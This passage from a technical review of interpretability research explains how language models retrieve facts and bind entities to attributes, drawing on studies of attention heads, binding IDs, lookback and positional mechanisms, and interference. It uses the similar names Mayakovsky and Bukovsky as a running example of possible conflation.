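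The 200 entities include no pairs with look-alike names, such as Mayakovsky and Bukovsky. The obvious next experiment would be to suppress Mayakovsky's cell and test the model's recall of facts about Bukovsky, Myaskovsky and Kirsanov. If recall fell for Bukovsky and Myaskovsky but not for Kirsanov, the cause would more likely be similar spelling than a shared milieu.

### Carrying an attribute to the last position

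Once the surname holds a mixture of attributes, attention has to move the right one to "of". Geva and colleagues showed when this happens by blocking attention between chosen positions, in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. They blocked it by setting the attention scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero.

Blocking the path from the name to the last position in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the path from the other words cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest drop in earlier layers. So the words "died in the city of" have their main effect on the last position in earlier layers than the name "Mayakovsky" does.

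To find out what attention adds at the last position, the researchers converted its output there into vocabulary scores. For 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, the top-scoring token in at least one attention layer was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP layers. That token had an average rank of about 1,000 in the enriched vector at the name, so attention was not simply copying the top-ranked token. When the researchers gave attention the name's early, unenriched vectors instead, extraction fell by as much as half.

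Some attention heads seem to store facts themselves. In 30.2 per cent of these extraction events in GPT-2, and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights link a token of the name directly to the attribute. Such heads could also cause conflation. If a head linked a surname fragment to "Moscow" because of Mayakovsky, it could push the model towards "Moscow" for anyone whose name contained that fragment. However, Geva and colleagues analysed tokens in isolation, while a head in a running model receives vectors that earlier layers have already changed.

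### Adding up the votes

A head that extracts "Moscow" doesn't decide the answer alone. Ferrando and colleagues show that, because every component adds its output to the residual stream and the last step is linear, the score of a token is a sum:

score("Moscow") = contributions of all attention heads + contributions of all MLP layers + contribution of the starting vector

If researchers treat the final normalisation as a fixed scaling, they can calculate separately how much each contribution raises or lowers a token's score.

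Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used this method on Pythia 2.8B. They found that the model gets to the right answer by adding several votes, none of which is reliable by itself. They sorted the attention heads by the part of the prompt that their votes came from:

- Subject heads draw on the name. They vote for attributes of that entity, whether or not the prompt asks for them.
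- Relation heads draw on words such as "is in the country of". They vote for many possible answers of the right type, with little regard to the entity.
- Mixed heads draw on both, and tend to favour the correct attribute.

A head is a subject head if more than ten times as much of its contribution to the correct answer's score comes from the name as from the relation words, and a relation head if the reverse is true. At the last position, the MLP layers also raise the scores of many answers of the right type. The correct answer usually scores highest because it is the only token whose score all these groups raise.

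Subject heads can promote wrong answers. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still strongly promotes "basketball". This does little harm because nothing else in the prompt supports a sport. When the question is about cities, promoting the wrong city is more likely to cause an error.

The following votes are invented, for the prompt "Vladimir Bukovsky died in the city of":

| Source of the votes | Cambridge | Moscow | dissident |
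|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed heads | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| MLP layers | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| **Total** | **6.5** | **6.0** | **4.5** |
| Total if the subject heads add 1.0 for "Moscow" because of Mayakovsky | 6.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 |

The subject heads give their highest score to "dissident", which is true of Bukovsky but is the wrong type of answer, and its total score is lower than that of "Cambridge". "Cambridge" scores 0.5 higher than "Moscow", which makes it about 1.6 times as likely after the softmax. A small contribution from facts about Mayakovsky would be enough to put "Moscow" ahead. The same would happen if the relation heads gave "Moscow" one more point because it is a common answer to questions about cities. Researchers could tell such a guess from a conflation by tracing the scores to their sources.

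Two studies differ on how much the relation being asked about affects what an attention head extracts from the name. In Geva and colleagues' account, the last position already encodes the relation and uses it to retrieve a matching attribute. Chughtai and colleagues found heads that extract the same attributes regardless of the relation.

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, studied 25 important heads in the upper half of the largest GPT-2 and mostly favored the additive account. They trained a second model to generate inputs that produce nearly the same output from a given head. If these inputs all share a property, the output presumably encodes it. For a prompt about who owned a product, one head's output encoded only that the product was related to audio. In general, the outputs of heads that attended to the name encoded the named entity's most prominent attribute,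 such as a person's profession or nationality, with no clear link to the requested fact.

Huang and colleagues also point out that Geva and colleagues examined each attention layer as a whole. A layer's output can match the requested attribute because the outputs of several heads add up, even if no single head selected it. Since 25 heads are a small part of the model, other heads may still respond to the question.

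If the additive account is right, what a name is best known for reaches the last position on almost any question. A model that had partly merged Bukovsky with Mayakovsky would then bring "poet" and "Moscow" into many answers, even when the question was about something else.

### The relation arrives before the entity

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested what the vector at a prompt's last position carries by patching it into another prompt with a different relation and entity. For example, the receiving prompt might be about the capital of France and the donor prompt about the official language of Japan. If the model still answers "Paris", the patch had no effect. "French" means that the model applied the donor's relation to the original country, and "Japanese" means that the patch carried over the donor's whole answer.

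In all four models, the relation won in the middle layers and the donor's answer won in the late layers. The table gives the layer where the relation won most often and the crossover layer, where the donor's answer overtook it. Agarwal tested every second layer, so these positions are approximate. The last two columns show the highest rates at any layer for patches from unrelated donor prompts.

| Model | Number of layers | Relation strongest | Crossover | Unrelated donor: its answer takes over | Unrelated donor: relation wins |
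|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 14 | 18 | 97.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 14 | 18 | 92.4% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 26 | 32 | 91.7% | 0.8% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 20 | 24 | 93.2% | 0.8% |

The check with unrelated donors showed that in the late layers, patching from almost any donor can make the model give the donor's answer. This is probably because the vector at the last position already holds a nearly finished answer, so replacing the vector replaces the answer. Wins for the entity in these layers are therefore weak evidence that entities compete. The middle-layer result is more reliable, because unrelated donors almost never produced a win for the relation there. Patching in random noise produced a structured win of either kind in at most 0.8 per cent of cases.

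In the early layers, the entity is missing from the last position but present elsewhere in the prompt. Agarwal also patched the entity's own position, for instance by replacing the vector at "France" with the one at "Japan". In early and middle layers, this changed the answer to the donor's in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, while patching the last position did so in only about 2.4 per cent. In late layers, patching the entity's position did so in 2 to 4 per cent of cases and patching the last position in 88 to 97 per cent. The pattern reversed at or close to the crossover layers in the table.

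For the Mayakovsky prompt, this suggests that the vector at "of" first represents something like "a city is needed here" and only later "Moscow". Until then, the vectors at the name would determine whether the model picks Mayakovsky or Bukovsky. Patching the surname's vector one layer at a time should therefore show when a model has lost the difference between them.

Agarwal's prompts were much simpler than that. Only two of the eight types, capitals and official languages, are about places. In the others, the model has to give, for example, the plural of a noun or the past tense of a verb, and the word itself serves as the entity. None of the eight types involves people with similar names, so the order of events could differ when the model has trouble identifying the subject.

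### Where a mix-up could enter

Similar entities could interfere with each other at each step in this account, but researchers have observed the conditions for the resulting error far more often than the error itself.

| Step | How a mix-up could arise | Closest observation |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the name | Shared tokens leave two names with similar vectors | Athletes' names keep some of this similarity, although the model recalls their sports correctly |
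| Adding attributes | MLP layers add attributes of a related or similarly named entity | "Bangkok" scores highly for Sukarno; Madrid and Atlético de Madrid share a cell |
| Carrying an attribute | A head delivers an attribute that belongs to a similarly named entity | GPT-2 treats "U of York" as Canadian |
| Adding the votes | Wrong answers of the right type outvote the correct one | Wrong attributes rank high in Pythia's output, but below or near a correct answer |

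York University is in Toronto, and the University of York is in England. In Huang and colleagues' York example, one attention head's output encoded a link to Canada for "York University" and "U of York" but not for "University of York". The model's next-token predictions followed the same pattern. After "U of York is located in", "Toronto" ranked second and "Canada" ninth. After "University of York is located in", the top twelve included "Yorkshire" and "England" but neither "Toronto" nor "Canada".

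This is the clearest observation in these studies of one entity's attribute appearing in response to a name that suggests another, with matching evidence from inside the model. It is only one case, and "U of York" is not quite a fair test because North Americans often shorten university names this way, so "U of" may itself have pointed the model towards Canada. The researchers also didn't test whether this head caused the prediction.

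The head's position also doesn't show where the error began. Huang and colleagues looked only at heads from layer 24 upwards, and earlier layers could already have turned "U of York" into something close to York University, leaving the head to pass on the error. Patching the vector at "York" from "University of York" into "U of York", one layer at a time, could settle this. If a patch at the end of the early MLP layers changed the answer from "Toronto" to "Yorkshire", the error would be in how the model had represented the name. If the patch failed at every layer, the cause would more likely be elsewhere in the prompt, such as in the "U of", which the heads can still read directly.

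## How does a model keep entities apart within one text?

When a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the model has to record, in the vectors it computes while reading, which person goes with which country. It often does this by adding a tag to both members of each pair. Researchers disagree about what the tag represents and have found that models also use methods that depend on the names themselves.

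### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt call the tag a binding ID. On their account, Alice and France share one ID, and Bob and Thailand share another. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country with the same ID. The ID doesn't depend on the name, so a different name in Alice's place would get the same ID.

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model attaches an ID by simple addition:

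Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

In the first line, the model's vectors at an entity's position are the sum of a part that represents the entity e, such as Alice, and a part that represents the binding ID k. The second line describes an attribute a, such as France, in the same way. An entity and its attribute have the same k, but the vectors that represent it, b_E(k) and b_A(k), can differ as long as the model treats them as a match.

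The researchers tested this account mainly on LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta, using texts like the one about Alice and Bob. They first tested "factorizability", which means that the only information in the vectors at a country's position that affects the answer is the country and its ID. They replaced a country's vectors in one text with those of the corresponding country from another, leaving the rest unchanged. If the first country in the donor text was Italy, for example, the model should answer "Rome" for Alice and still answer "Bangkok" for Bob. The results fitted this prediction. When the researchers replaced Alice's vectors as well, the model associated the new person with the new country, and a question about Alice produced roughly equal probabilities for all the candidates.

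The second test checked whether the matching depended on position. LLaMA adds information about position separately in each layer, so the researchers could change where a vector appeared to be without altering the vector itself. They gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two people until they had swapped. The answers hardly changed, whereas they would have reversed if the model had matched people to countries by position. Moving the countries had a small effect, because the model slightly favoured whichever country appeared later, whoever the question was about.

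The most direct test swapped only the IDs. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average at the first. This cancels out the countries themselves and leaves an estimate of b_A(1) − b_A(0), the difference between the two IDs. They added this difference to the first country's vectors and subtracted it from the second's, then did the same with the people. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer the text supports, corrected for its preference for later countries.

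| IDs exchanged | Have ID 0 | Have ID 1 | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Alice, France | Bob, Thailand | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | Alice, Thailand | Bob, France | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | Bob, France | Alice, Thailand | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | Bob, Thailand | Alice, France | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Exchanging one set of IDs made the model pair Alice with Thailand almost every time. Exchanging both sets paired Alice with France again and restored the correct answers. Using random vectors of the same length instead left accuracy at 0.97 or above, so the effect depends on the particular directions that represent the IDs.

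The same kind of exchange worked in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model tested. IDs also carried over between tasks. In texts with three people, the model's accuracy was 0.88 with ID differences taken from the capitals task itself, 0.80 with differences from texts about people's favourite foods, and 0.71 with differences from texts about coloured shapes. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33.

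Binding worked differently in one task, where the researchers gave Tulu 13B, a model trained to follow instructions, a list of lettered options such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They then copied vectors into this prompt from one with the letters swapped. Copying them at just two tokens, the end of the word "Negative" or "Positive" and the space after it, changed almost all the answers. The text at these tokens was the same in both prompts, so the vectors there must have contained the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this "direct binding", because the model stores one member of the pair with the other and needs no tag.

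### Close tags and the order of mention

Binding IDs are useful only if the model can tell them apart. To find out when it can, Feng and Steinhardt removed the difference between the IDs of two pairs in LLaMA 13B, which reduced its accuracy to chance, or about 50 per cent. They then added new IDs by combining known ones in different proportions. Accuracy stayed near chance when the two new IDs were close together but was high when they were far apart, even for combinations well outside the range of the original IDs.

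A likely reason, the researchers speculate, is that some attention heads compare IDs. If France and Thailand had nearly the same ID, a head comparing each country's ID with Bob's would give both nearly the same score. A model can therefore confuse two people in a text even when their names have nothing in common.

In these texts the first person always has ID 0 and the second ID 1, so the ID could just be a record of order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that order explains much of the ID. They gave Llama 2 7B texts that listed the contents of seven boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They then collected the vectors at the box's name in the question and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, one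 direction arranged the boxes in the order they appeared in the text.

Moving a vector along this direction changed the model's answer. For a question about Box Z, which holds the coffee, one step produced "stone", and two or three steps produced "map". Four steps produced "string", which is in the fifth box, skipping the coat in the fourth. The direction therefore works more like a continuous scale than a row of separate slots, and each item occupies a range on it.

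This finding can be consistent with position independence because the order of the boxes is separate from their token positions. Adding filler such as "I will find out that" to the start of a text moves every box to a later token without changing which box comes first. Dai and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of the filler and a box's place on the scale. The model could produce both results by assigning IDs according to order as it processes the text, then matching those IDs without using token positions.

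When Dai and colleagues rewrote their texts so that the objects and boxes appeared in the same order but had no stated relation, as in "the coffee and Box Z are scattered around", the ordering direction still tracked the order almost as well as before. A model therefore needs more than order to distinguish a stated fact from two nouns that happen to be close together. The study also covers only the vectors in the question, so it doesn't show how the model creates the order information.

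### Looking back for the answer

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the order information from the story to the answer in Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers. In the paper's short stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob might fill the first with beer and Carla the second with coffee, and the model is then asked what Carla believes the second container holds.

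The researchers found that the model repeatedly uses an operation called a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information, such as "second character". One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token, alongside the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model will need the payload. Attention compares the pointer with the addresses and fetches the payload stored with the matching one. The address serves as the attention key and the payload as the value.

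The answer about Carla requires two lookbacks:

1. The pointer at the end of the question contains the order of Carla and of the container. It matches the address at "coffee", and the payload is the order of the drink, which is second.
2. "Second drink" then becomes a new pointer. It leads back to "coffee" again, and this time the payload is the word itself.

To check that the model goes through the intermediate step, Prakash and colleagues used a patch that should produce an answer that is wrong for both stories. They took the vector at the prompt's final colon from a second story, in which Carla goes first and the drink is tea, and copied it into the run on the original story. Between layers 34 and 52, the patch changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", the first drink in the original story. After layer 56, it changed the answer to "tea". So the vector initially contains a reference to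 the first drink, whatever that is, and only later a particular word.

The researchers ran each experiment on 80 stories whose questions the model had answered correctly. Each story had only two characters, so the results don't show how well the method works for a long list. The researchers also tested stories which state that one character can observe the other. In these, the model uses an additional lookback to bring information about the observed character into its answer about the observer. Answering correctly about one entity therefore sometimes involves using facts about another.

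By March 2026, *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* had described binding by order as a common finding, but the evidence for it was strongest in short texts.

### Three ways to find the answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models combine order with two other methods when lists are longer. The positional mechanism uses the answer's position in the list. The lexical mechanism uses the name in the question to find what the text says about it. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer's token.

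In ordinary use, all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers used pairs of prompts that list what four people love and then ask about one of them:

| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth | The question is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann: ale | Joe: jam | Pete: pie | Tim: tea | Tim |
| Donor | Joe: ale | Ann: pie | Pete: jam | Tim: tea | Ann |

They copied the vector at the last token from the donor into the run on the original. They did this at the last layer before the model fetches the answer, when the vector should still contain only the information needed to find it. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer:

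| What the copied vector makes the model look for | Mechanism | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The second item, because Ann comes second in the donor | Positional | jam |
| What Ann loves | Lexical | ale |
| The token "pie", the donor's answer | Reflexive | pie |
| No change, so the model still answers about Tim | None | tea |

The reflexive mechanism is useful for questions like "Who loves tea?". Because attention never uses later tokens, the vector at "Tim" can't record what Tim loves. But the vector at "tea" can store a pointer to Tim. The model uses the word "tea" in the question to retrieve that pointer, which then leads to "Tim".

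A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie" itself, so the researchers changed the donor's answer to "cod", which does not appear in the original text. With the vector from the same layer, the model did not answer "cod". With the vector from one layer later, after the model had fetched the answer, it did. This rules out a general reluctance to name things that the text doesn't mention, so the earlier vector contained a pointer to something missing from the original text.

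Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks. With 20 groups of entities in the text, the positional mechanism worked well for the first and last groups but explained only about 20 per cent of the models' behaviour for groups in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the right position. The rest mostly followed the lexical or reflexive mechanism. The lexical mechanism mattered more when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism mattered more when it came first.

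The researchers combined the three in a formula for the score of each group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ_p²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

The three mechanisms point to groups p, l and r. N is a bell curve centred on p, so the positional mechanism also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. The curve's width, σ_p, depends on p's position in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the other two mechanisms each favour a single group. The researchers estimated the weights and the width from the model's behaviour, and let w_lex and w_ref vary along the list.

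For Gemma 2 2B, the formula's probabilities matched the model's with an average score of 0.95, where 1 means identical. A purely positional rule that chose one group scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. The researchers compared the formula with averages over many patched runs. An average can be much more regular than any single run, so the score of 0.95 doesn't mean that the formula correctly predicts 95 per cent of individual answers.

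These results limit the earlier accounts but don't overturn them. Feng and Steinhardt, and Prakash and colleagues, worked mostly with lists of two or three pairs, where the positional mechanism is reliable. The lexical mechanism resembles direct binding, since in both the model appears to store one member of a pair with the other. Direct binding, which Feng and Steinhardt treated as an exception, may be common in longer texts.

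### Several facts about each entity

Most of these texts give each entity one attribute, but a biography gives many, and the model has to match each one to a relation as well as a person. For example, a text that gives two poets' places of birth and death contains four places, and an ID for each poet isn't enough to distinguish where that poet was born from where they died.

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found that Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B arrange facts about entities in a kind of grid. One direction in the models' vectors represents the order of the entities, and another represents the order of the relations. Suppose a text says that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, and that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Berlin belongs in the cell for the second entity and the second relation.

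To test whether the models use this grid, the researchers asked questions by analogy, such as "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?". The question doesn't mention living anywhere, so the model has to infer the relation from the example. When the researchers shifted the vector at the example's attribute to the next relation, the original answer's score fell and the score of the answer in the next cell rose. Disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while equal disturbances in random directions had little effect. The grid also appeared in 13 arrangements of entities and relations, including some in which not every entity had every relation.

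The grid reflects the meaning of relations as well as order. Dai and colleagues wrote texts in which some relations were close in meaning, such as "works as" and "serves as", and others were not, such as "hates being". Attributes with similar relations had similar vectors within the grid. By analogy, a model might more easily confuse where Mayakovsky lived with where he worked than with whom he disliked, but they did not test for such errors.

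It is also unclear how far one system of tags serves every text. Feng and Steinhardt's IDs carried over between tasks, but in the grid study, a projection that identified cells well for one subject, such as cities, often did worse for another. The fit improved when the researchers shifted the vectors by the average difference between the two subjects, though they calculated this shift separately for each cell, so some improvement was to be expected. The two results are compatible, because Feng and Steinhardt transferred only the differences between IDs, and a shift that affected all IDs equally would not change those differences.

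In all these accounts, changing the vectors that link entities to attributes changes the model's answers. The two studies by Dai and colleagues also locate the relevant information in a few directions in the middle layers. The accounts differ over whether the vectors contain an arbitrary label, a place in an order, or something that also reflects meaning. The grid study used synthetic texts, so the layout could be less regular in ordinary prose, although a language model had rephrased some of the texts to sound more natural.

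### When the facts change

A story can also change a fact it stated earlier. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Next comes an instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R, followed by a question about what Box R contains. A model could rewrite its record of all the boxes as soon as it reads about the swap, or it could keep the old record and apply the swap only when it has to answer.

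The evidence favours the second possibility. Copying in a vector from another prompt at the full stop after the swap affected only the box in the question. Doing so at the end of the prompt had a stronger effect and worked for all three boxes. According to Oh and Demberg, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) similarly concluded that models combine the relevant information once the question arrives and do not update their record step by step.

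With only 38 of its 672 attention heads active, Gemma 2 9B answered 89 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 100 per cent for the full model and 34 per cent for random sets of 38 heads. One group of these heads seemed to determine which place in the list the model retrieves the object from. Oh and Demberg copied only the attention weights of this group from a prompt that pointed to a different place in the list, and the score of the object at that place in the original text rose by 6.79. When they instead copied the weights from a prompt with different objects but the same order, the score of the new object rose by only 0.26. These heads therefore pass on a location and very little about the object itself.

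The researchers tested whether these heads find the location by matching binding IDs. They changed the ID in the question, the IDs in the text, or both. If so, either change alone should redirect attention to the wrong box, and making both changes should cancel the effect, as exchanging both sets of IDs did for Alice and Bob. The table shows how far attention moved towards the wrong pair, on a logarithmic scale.

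| Change | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID in the question | 2.66 | 0.26 | −0.46 | 0.18 |
| IDs in the text | 2.08 | 0.29 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Both | −0.12 | −0.04 | 1.69 | 0.98 |
| Random direction | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.10 | 0.17 |

Gemma 2 9B behaved as predicted, but changing the question's ID moved the focus of attention to the other pair in only 47 per cent of cases. Gemma 3 12B showed the same pattern much more weakly. In the Llama models, changing the question's ID had little effect, and the two changes did not cancel. Either these models match IDs in some other way, or the method of estimating IDs did not capture the IDs in their questions.

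If a model keeps its original record of a fact after the text changes that fact, the outdated version remains available. If the model then fails to redirect its search, it could answer "rabbit" for Box R. It would appear to have confused two boxes, even if it had kept them distinct throughout.

### How training produces binding IDs

Models develop binding IDs during training without anyone designing them in. Li and Webb (2026) investigated why in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained small networks from scratch on sequences of the form "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens in new pairings each time, so a network could not succeed by learning that Bob is usually tall.

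After training, the researchers swapped the IDs at the last token, where the sequence repeats one of the entities. They measured the "flip rate", which is how often the network then gave the other entity's attribute. They estimated the IDs from half of the entities and tested them on the other half, so an ID that worked could not be specific to a name.

The flip rate depended on the variety of the training data. It was 100 per cent when any token could be an entity in one sequence and an attribute in another, but 44 per cent when every token had a fixed role. The rate was only 23 per cent with a vocabulary of five tokens, perhaps because there were few enough possible sequences for the network to memorise each one. With larger vocabularies it was at or near 100 per cent.

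The architecture mattered much less. A network of only MLP layers, with no attention, also reached a flip rate of 100 per cent. Transformers may use attention heads to compare IDs, but the study shows that a network can develop IDs without them.

Li and Webb used two pairs per sequence, so their result doesn't show whether an ID is a label or a place in an order. It does suggest that how a model binds depends on its training data. In ordinary language, many words have a fairly fixed role. For example, "red" is usually an attribute and "Bukovsky" is usually an entity. That resembles the condition in which IDs were weaker, but real training data is also much more varied than the experiment's, which should favour IDs.

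### What this means for similar names

Suppose a text says that Vladimir Mayakovsky carries a red notebook and Vladimir Bukovsky a blue one. A tag based on order would be "first" for Mayakovsky and "second" for Bukovsky, and it would be the same if their names were Alice and Bob. The lexical mechanism has to match the name in the question with a name in the text, so similar names should be harder to match correctly. This is an inference from how the mechanisms work, since the experiments above did not vary how similar the names were.

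Feng and Steinhardt ran the closest test, using texts with two people of the same name, such as Carol from Italy and Carol from Japan. The model always answered correctly when asked what one of the Carols liked. Swapping one set of IDs reversed the answers, and swapping both sets restored them. IDs can therefore keep two people apart even when their names are identical. But the researchers specified which Carol they meant, and without "from Italy" the model would have had no way to choose the right ID.

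The same limitation applies to the two Vladimirs. Before the model can use the tag "second", it has to match the name "Bukovsky" in the question to the second person. If it matches the name to Mayakovsky instead, it will retrieve the tag "first" and answer "red", even though the tags are distinct. A tag that doesn't depend on spelling protects the link between a person and a notebook, but the model can still match the question to the wrong person.

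Similar names affect the lexical mechanism more directly. In one experiment, Gur-Arieh and colleagues prevented the name in the question from attending to any of the entities in the text, and Gemma 2 2B still answered 90 per cent of the questions correctly. The lexical signal can therefore come from the question's name alone, which the model must compare with information about names stored at the attributes. If the comparison works like an ordinary attention score, the gap between the right notebook's score and the wrong one's shrinks as the stored vectors for Mayakovsky and Bukovsky become more alike in the directions the comparison uses. Questions that ask for a name, such as "Who carries the blue notebook?", could have a similar problem, because a reflexive pointer to one Vladimir might partly match the other.

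Models can keep entities apart even when their names share a word. Many of these experiments used names such as "Box A" and "Box Q", which differ in only one letter, and the models usually distinguished them. In these names, though, the letter is a whole token with its own starting vector. Two long surnames that split into several fragments, some of them the same, would be harder to keep apart.

The tags might also depend on names more than they seem to. Dai and colleagues found that relations with similar meanings lie close together in their grid. If entities with similar names did too, the tags for the two Vladimirs would be closer than those for Alice and Bob, and Feng and Steinhardt showed that models confuse tags that are close together. Limits on how many bindings a model can keep at once could add to the confusion. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports another possible cause, which is that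 a single token's vector contains information about both the current entity and the previous one.

A list of 20 people could help show whether a model mixes up entities by position or by name. Bukovsky would be tenth, where the positional mechanism is weak, Mayakovsky would be third, and the model would be asked what Bukovsky is carrying. If it confused positions, it would usually answer with the notebook of the ninth or eleventh person. If it confused names, it would answer with Mayakovsky's notebook, and this error should become rarer if the third person were called Alice instead.

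## When does a model assign a fact to the wrong entity in a text?

Language models give more wrong answers about a text when it lists more entities, gives more values for the same name, or puts two statements in one clause. These errors include conflations, but a model can also give no answer or repeat an outdated fact about the right entity. Only some studies distinguish between these types of error, and hardly any test whether similar names make conflation more likely.

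### Too many entities

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many entity-task pairs small open models can keep track of. Each text lists K entities, each with a one-word task. A block of filler tokens may follow, and the text ends with a question about one entity's task. The model's answer is the highest-scoring of 25 possible task words, so random guessing would be right 4 per cent of the time.

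To compare models, the researchers rescaled recall so that 1 is the model's own score with a single pair and 0 is the score for guessing:

r(K) = (p(K) − b) / (p(1) − b)

Here p(K) is the share of correct answers with K pairs, and b is 0.04. The capacity measure, K50, is the number of pairs at which r falls to one half. For a model that is right 96 per cent of the time with one pair, K50 is the number of pairs at which it is right 50 per cent of the time.

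Among 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, K50 rose with the number of parameters N:

K50 = cN^0.82

where c is a constant. On this fit, doubling a model's size multiplies its capacity by about 1.8. The fit is fairly good (R² = 0.73), but the models come from only four families, and the confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25. The researchers also found the pattern after seeing the data and have yet to confirm it on new models.

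A coarser test of 30 models, with up to 12 billion parameters each, showed that size doesn't always help. It measured the smallest number of pairs at which recall had fallen more than halfway to the level of guessing. In the Pythia family, this threshold was 3 pairs at 410 million parameters and 4 at 12 billion, and it never exceeded 6 in between. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 3 pairs at 0.5 billion parameters to 24 (the highest value the test could record) at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion.

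Models with pre-2023 training recipes had a median threshold of 3, compared with 16 for newer ones, though the two groups overlapped. They also differed in data, architecture and other ways, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. Among models below 3 billion parameters, the researchers found no clear difference between old and new recipes after accounting for size, but only three of those models were new. All the models in the study are far smaller than the frontier models of 2026, and the fit doesn't show how many pairs a frontier model could handle.

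Unrelated text also reduces recall. With eight pairs and no filler, eight models had a median accuracy of 54 per cent. With 256 filler tokens before the question, the median fell to 20 per cent. This is only slightly better than the 12.5 per cent expected from a model that remembers the eight listed tasks but not whose they are, and so picks one at random. *Legible Failures* (2026) uses this baseline for a very similar test.

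Some of this loss can't be conflation, because filler also lowered recall when the text contained only one pair. The median loss in that case was 14 percentage points, and Pythia-410M lost 54. Filler roughly halved capacity measured against each model's single-pair score without filler, but hardly changed it when the single-pair text also contained filler.

A pair's position in the list also affected recall. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that models did best on the earliest pairs, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found that the positional signal was weak only in the middle of long lists. The filler between the last pairs and the question may explain the difference.

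Recall scores alone don't show whether a model has lost a pair or just failed to find it. Suppose that it keeps a pair with probability s, finds a pair it has kept with probability a, and otherwise guesses:

p = b + (1 − b) · s · a

An accuracy of 52 per cent could equally result from a model losing half of its pairs and retrieving all the rest, or from it keeping every pair but retrieving only half.

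Accuracy on single questions can also be a poor guide to how often a longer answer contains a mistake. If a model recalls each of ten facts about two poets correctly 95 per cent of the time, it could get all ten right in anywhere from 50 per cent of texts, if no two errors occur in the same text, to 95 per cent, if the errors always occur together.

### Several values for one name

A text may also give several values for the same thing, such as a patient's successive blood pressure readings. Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier information disrupts memory for later information, and retroactive interference when the reverse happens.

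Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested proactive interference by repeatedly assigning new values to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform". The models had to give the latest value in each category. Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. At 400 updates per category, all but one of the medium-sized models scored zero.

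The length of the text doesn't explain this result. When Wang and Sun kept the length constant and varied how many categories the model had to track, Llama 4 Maverick scored nearly 100 per cent with two categories and below 5 per cent with 46. Telling models to forget or ignore the earlier values helped very little.

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value in the same sequences. This compared retroactive interference, where later values disrupt recall of the first, with proactive interference, where earlier values disrupt recall of the latest. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94 per cent for both questions. With 300, it was 25 per cent for the first value and 3 per cent for the latest. Retroactive interference affected every model less than proactive interference did, the reverse of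 the usual finding in people. The difference was very large for OpenAI's o1 but small for Claude Opus 4.5.

They also sorted about 15,000 errors, including some from 15 further models that had completed only part of the test:

| What the model returned | Errors when asked for the first value | Errors when asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value from the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
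| A value from a different category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value that was not in the text | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| A near match to the right value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

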